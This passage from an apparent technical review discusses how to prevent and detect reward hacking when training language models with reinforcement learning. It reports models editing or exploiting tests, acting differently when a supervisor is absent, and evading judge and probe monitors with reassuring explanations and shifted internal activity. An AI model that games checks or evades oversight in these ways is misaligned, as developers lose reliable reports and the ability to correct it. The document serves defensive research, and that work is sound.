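1. **Verify each demonstration against the real goal.** A filter that uses the training reward keeps every successful exploit, and it also makes exploits more concentrated. If the teacher solves a hard problem honestly in 10% of attempts, exploits the test in 5% and fails in the rest, exploits make up a third of what passes the filter. In *Countdown-Code*, a check of the expression against the original numbers was enough. For ordinary programming tasks, run the solution against a protected copy of the tests, plus some tests that the teacher never saw, and reject any demonstration that edits the test files.

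2. **Check all of them if possible.** A spot check of 300 demonstrations that finds no exploits is still compatible with a rate of about 1%, and 1.2% was enough to do serious damage. Verification costs less here than during reinforcement learning, since the developer has to do it only once for a fixed set.

3. **Read some of the reasoning.** Look for solutions that are correct but treat the tests as the goal, and either remove them or ask the teacher for new ones. This is a matter of judgement. Honest programmers think about tests too, so a filter for the word "test" would throw out good work.

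4. **Look at the hard problems separately.** These are where the policy most needs help and where the teacher is most likely to have cheated. If verification removes nearly all the demonstrations for a type of problem, the warm start won't raise the honest rate there, and it is safer to leave those problems out of the first stage of training.

5. **Measure both baseline rates again after the warm start.** Compare the counts for each prompt with those from before. A rise in the honest rate is good news only if the exploit rate hasn't risen with it. A low exploit rate is weak reassurance, since the *Countdown-Code* models all looked clean at this point, and Deng and colleagues found that the initial rate doesn't settle when hacking takes over. A short trial of reinforcement learning is more informative.

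6. **Run the trial from more than one starting point.** Compare the original model, the model after the warm start and, if the budget allows, a version trained on demonstrations that passed a stricter filter. If only the warm-started model begins to cheat, suspect the demonstrations. If the original model cheats and the other two don't, the warm start is at least delaying the exploit.

7. **Watch for a loss of variety.** For each problem, count how many different correct approaches appear in, say, 64 attempts, and how many problems the policy solves at least once. In *Echo Chamber*, reinforcement learning made single attempts more accurate, but towards the end of training the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. A warm start on one teacher's style can narrow the policy before that process even begins. If the only approach left then fails on harder problems, few honest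 successes remain to compete with an exploit. Several different verified solutions per problem should help, as should stopping the supervised training once the honest rate levels off.

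## Controlling the search while training runs

A developer chooses the reward, the tasks and the demonstrations before a run begins. During the run, a few settings control how widely the policy searches and how strongly it reacts to what it finds. Most of these settings make both honest solutions and exploits easier to find, so the best values depend on which is rarer.

### How many rollouts to draw

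A behaviour with probability p appears at least once in n rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, whether it is honest or not. Suppose one behaviour has a probability of 2% and another 0.1%:

| Rollouts | Chance of seeing the 2% behaviour | Chance of seeing the 0.1% behaviour | Chance of seeing only the 2% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 64 | 73% | 6.2% | 68% |
| 256 | 99% | 23% | 77% |
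| 1,024 | Almost 100% | 64% | 36% |

If the honest solution is more common than the exploit, the last column gives the chance that a batch reinforces honest solutions and no exploits. This chance peaks at 82% with about 150 rollouts. Beyond that, extra rollouts mainly make the exploit more likely to be found.

If the exploit is more common than the honest solution, the same column gives the chance that a batch reinforces only the exploit, and 150 rollouts is the worst choice. The developer would need about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of including an honest solution. Raising the rate of honest solutions with easier tasks or demonstrations is probably more efficient than sampling that many.

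Drawing fewer rollouts per batch can delay a rare exploit but rarely prevents it. The delay fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that more rollouts per prompt can hasten onset. But a typical 200-step run draws 51,200 rollouts, so an exploit with a 0.1% chance per rollout would appear about 51 times even if training never made it more likely. Its probability would have to be below about 1 in 74,000 for the run to have an even chance of never sampling it.

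### Temperature, learning rate and drift

**Temperature** controls how closely sampling follows the policy's own probabilities. At temperature T, each option's probability becomes proportional to p^(1/T), so a high temperature makes unlikely options more common. Take a policy that chooses between an honest attempt (10%), an exploit (0.1%) and a failure (89.9%):

| Temperature | Honest attempt | Exploit |
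|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 0.006% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 15.5% | 0.45% |

Raising the temperature to 1.3 makes the exploit 4.5 times as common and the honest attempt only 1.6 times as common. A low temperature is therefore better when a policy's exploits are rarer than its honest solutions, and a high one is better when they are more common. This is only a rough guide, because a language model applies the temperature to every token and a behaviour can take many tokens. Deng and colleagues sampled at 0.7 in their SimHack runs, and their models still found the exploit.

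**The learning rate** sets how far each update moves the policy. In the softmax model, halving it doubles the number of steps needed for all learning, including honest learning. This could explain why SimHack's recipe with a lower learning rate apparently never reached onset. *Steering RL Training* used the same model and loophole at the higher rate, and exploits overtook correct answers after 80 to 100 steps. At the lower rate, which was three-sevenths as high, this would take between 190 and 230 steps, and SimHack's runs on that model averaged about 190 steps. A developer who compares learning rates should therefore look at how much the policy has learned by onset, as well as when onset occurs.

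**A drift penalty** discourages the policy from moving away from the starting policy π₀. The usual version subtracts β · KL from the average reward, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two policies' answer probabilities differ. For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Two answers that earn the same reward keep their starting ratio, whatever the value of β, so the penalty should prevent lock-in. If correct answers start at 20% and exploits at 0.1%, the honest solution keeps its lead of 200 to 1. On a harder problem, where correct answers start at 0.01%, the exploit keeps a lead of 10 to 1.

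The strength of the penalty, β, matters when the exploit earns more reward than the honest solution. An extra reward of 0.01 multiplies the exploit's odds by 2.7 if β is 0.01, but by about 22,000 if β is 0.001.

Most SimHack runs used a β of 0.001, and exploits often became dominant even though they earned no more reward than correct answers. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model can learn an exploit on problems it can't solve and then use it on problems it can solve.

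*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises drift only in the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, not in its answers. On three tasks, this kept the hacking rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. This is surprising, because the penalty doesn't make exploits any less rewarding than honest answers. The paper's experiments suggest that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the prompt, so the penalty may stop exploits from spreading in this way. It presumably wouldn't stop an exploit that doesn't depend on such a change.

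### Paying for novelty

In games and robotics, developers often encourage exploration with a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reviews several kinds. The simplest counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives a larger reward for rarely visited ones. Others train a second network to predict something about what the agent will see, and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong.

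A bonus for prediction errors can trap the agent. In one experiment, researchers put a screen showing random images in a simulated maze, and the agent kept watching it. The predictor can't learn to predict random images, so the bonus never runs out. A developer who trained an agent to play Pokémon had a similar problem with the game's visually noisy bushes.

Forbes and colleagues proposed two ways to add such a bonus without changing which policy is best. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) adds the bonus as usual, then subtracts the whole amount on the last step. Generalized reward matching (GRM) includes versions that subtract each bonus after a fixed number of steps. Both need rollouts that end, and neither can guarantee that the best policy stays the same if a bonus depends on the agent's later actions. In two small grid tasks, the methods stopped agents from settling on a worse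 policy and sometimes sped up learning.

They did not carry over to *Montezuma's Revenge*, where *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that neither method beat the plain novelty bonus. The fading advice of Behboudian and colleagues did not beat it either. PBIM probably failed because the rollouts are long. To cancel a bonus in the discounted return, a later penalty must be larger by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step rollout leads to a penalty of about 23,000 at the end.

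Their new method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. Suppose the best action is worth 10 in ordinary reward, and another is worth 9 but also earns a novelty bonus of 3. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1, so the first action stays ahead. ADOPS beat the plain bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*. However, its exact guarantee requires the true value of each action, and in practice it uses a critic's estimates.

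In group-relative training of language models, PBIM's bonuses and deductions cancel out for the same reason that potential-based shaping does, and ADOPS needs a critic, which this kind of training lacks. All of these methods leave an exploit optimal if it earns the most training reward. The novelty bonus also rewards the agent for finding new exploits.

### Capable models that stop exploring

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether better exploration would make language models behave more safely. They converted a set of small grid games from 2017 into text. Each game has a training reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games.

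In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step on and off a single arrow instead. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached a training reward of about 22, while their hidden score ended near zero.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a training reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Before training, none of the models had shown such a gap between reward and hidden score.

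Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, and training reinforces this before the model ever tries the safer route. They tested several fixes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Giving credit for single steps instead of whole rollouts | Same behaviour |
| Asking the model to consider unexplored areas | More exploration at first, then the same shortcut |
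| Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of 2 | Same behaviour |
| A small entropy bonus (0.01) | Same exploits |
| A large entropy bonus (0.1) | Incoherent output |

An *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The bonus makes individual moves more varied, but completing a lap takes a long series of moves in a new direction.

Poor exploration is a convincing explanation for the smaller models' looping in Boat Race. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the game and earned a training reward of about 24, slightly more than looping gave. If the smaller models had found laps first, they might have kept doing them.

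The explanation is weaker for Absent Supervisor. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns more training reward than the safe route, so a model that had explored both would still learn to prefer the shortcut.

The fixes also did not include the most direct one, sampling more rollouts. Every run used groups of four. A behaviour with a 1% probability appears in about 4% of groups that size, but in 47% of groups of 64.

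### Confining updates to trusted directions

Another approach limits what training can change, rather than what the policy tries. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that weights move differently in runs that learn to hack. They compared the main direction of change at step 20 with that at step 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run, where 1 means identical. It was about 0.2 lower in a hacking run, and fell below 0.1 in some layers.

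Their method has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean demonstrations and record how each weight matrix changes.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by size, to find the K largest directions of change.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each update that lies along those K directions, and give the larger directions more weight.

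They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. With five or ten trusted directions, heavy exploitation took about 200 steps to appear. With only one, exploitation still hadn't reached that level after 400 steps.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
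|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The last column overstates how long the protection lasts. The batch settings imply about 95 steps per pass, so two passes end around step 190, just before the models with five and ten directions began to exploit the loophole.

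Restricting updates to fewer directions delays the exploit longer, but it also limits the learning of honest skills. Discarding most of each update may slow training, which could account for part of the delay. The comparison doesn't include a run with ordinary updates and a lower learning rate to test this.

### Signs that an exploit is spreading

The most direct sign that a model is learning an exploit is a falling score on a check that training doesn't use, such as a second set of tests. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the share of answers that passed the training tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

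The honest pass rate can start to fall well before exploits become common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems with three loopholes in the tests. The honest pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Sustained hacking, which they define as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164.

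**A jump in the standard deviation of scores within a group** can be a sign that the policy has found an exploit. On a problem that the policy never solves, every rollout gets the same score, so the standard deviation is zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, one exploit in a group of 16 raises it to 0.24. It reaches 0.5 when half the rollouts are exploits, then returns to zero once they all are, so a developer who looks only late in the run could miss the jump. An honest breakthrough produces the same pattern, so someone has to read the high-scoring rollouts to tell the two apart. The signal is clearest on hard problems, because the standard deviation is already at its maximum on problems that the policy solves half the time.

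**Probes that forecast onset.** Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model during training about a fixed set of known exploits. They asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two other language models graded the replies. The probe score is the share of exploits for which the model answered all three questions well.

The model began to judge correctness around step 27, to predict the test results around step 47, and to explain exploits around step 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. It also added information beyond the current hacking rate. Checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5% but a high probe score averaged a 37% hacking rate 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints with a hacking rate of 15% to 30% and a low probe score.

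This is a useful warning, but the researchers chose the threshold of 0.35 to describe runs they had already seen. The questions also need examples of exploits, so the probe may not help with a loophole that nobody has found. In these runs, the honest pass rate peaked about 24 steps before the probe crossed its threshold. Although confirming a peak takes a few more evaluations, a good set of hidden tests may give as much warning as the probe.

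### Stopping early or going back

The simplest response to hacking is to stop training and keep the checkpoint with the highest honest score, so developers should save checkpoints often. Deng and colleagues judged SimHack's task orders as if training had stopped when hacking began, but it is better to act earlier, because in the run that Beigi and colleagues describe, the honest pass rate had been falling for about 60 steps by the time hacking was sustained.

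Stopping training gives up whatever the model could still have learned. The alternative is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue, but this only makes sense if the tasks or the reward change first. Otherwise the exploit still earns as much reward as before, and the policy will probably find it again.

Repairing the reward and continuing to train the hacked model is risky, because hacking can return quickly if the reward becomes flawed again. Beigi and colleagues took a model at step 180, when 40% of its answers were exploits, and switched to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed reward, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The probe score had stayed at about 0.73 throughout, so the repaired reward had suppressed the exploits without removing them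 from the model.

A checkpoint from before the probe score rose should be safer, although all of these experiments continued from step 180, so none tested an earlier one. Going back that far means repeating more training, but it matters if other loopholes may remain.

The repair also has to close every loophole. When the researchers closed two of the three, the model moved to the third. After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of its answers exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one was left open.

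### Screening or penalising suspect rollouts

A developer who can't close the loophole can try to detect exploits during training. *Screening* removes suspect rollouts from the update, while a *penalty* keeps them and lowers their reward. Wu and Tang's Advantage Modification is one such penalty.

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), with three runs of 200 steps for each combination. Without any countermeasure, the trained model hacked about 79% of the time.

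- **A perfect detector**, which knew the true label of every rollout, brought hacking down to about 0% with a penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.
- **A probe** that read the model's internal activity prevented hacking in all three runs with a penalty. With screening, one run learned to hack.
- **A language-model judge** was right only about half the time during training, but it caught most of the exploits. With a penalty, none of its runs had a hacking rate above 20%. With screening, two of the three runs learned to hack.

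At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. A penalty discourages honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, whereas screening only discards them.

Screening fails when too many exploits appear. Suppose a group of 16 contains 14 exploits and two failures, and the detector removes 13 of the exploits. The remaining exploit is then compared only with the two failures, so it gets a large positive advantage. Screening also doesn't discourage related behavior. Even with the perfect detector, answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the tests became more common.

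A penalty fails when it is too small. With the usual rewards of 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, a penalty of 3 left a detected exploit with 0.5. If the detector catches 90% of exploits, an exploit earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is still more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer. One of the three runs with a detector of this accuracy did learn to hack. If the detector catches a share q of the exploits, the penalty has to exceed 3/q for an exploit to earn less than a wrong answer. That comes to about 3.3 for a detector that catches 90%, and 6 for one that catches half.

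Honest attempts also have to earn more than the exploit. If the same detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts and the policy solves a share c of its problems, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3c − 0.3 on average. This exceeds the exploit's 0.8 only when c is above 20%, roughly the model's solve rate at the start. The detector might therefore be good enough on easier problems but not on harder ones.

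Three runs per combination are too few for confidence, and a larger study gave less encouraging results. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated each condition ten times and trained for up to 400 steps. Simple penalties based on a probe or a judge mostly failed. Models learned to get past the judge with reassuring explanations and printed test results, and to get past the probe by changing their internal activity. Google's accidental penalty on a Gemini model's written reasoning, described earlier, similarly led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

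The disagreement probably comes partly from how the researchers trained the probes. The 2025 probe was trained on exploits of the same loophole, while the standard 2026 probe was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from the same environment, it suppressed hacking again, although in new runs the models' internal activity still shifted to evade it. They now recommend screening instead of penalties when the detector is a probe, because screening didn't teach models this kind of evasion. When the detector is a judge, they recommend using a more capable model.

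They also recommend training on easier problems, where they found some of the best evidence that an honest head start can last. Without a detector, every run on their hard problems learned to hack, compared with 60% of the runs on an easier set. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps changed the hacking rate very little, so in the runs that stayed honest, the easier problems seem to have done more than delay the exploit by a few dozen steps.
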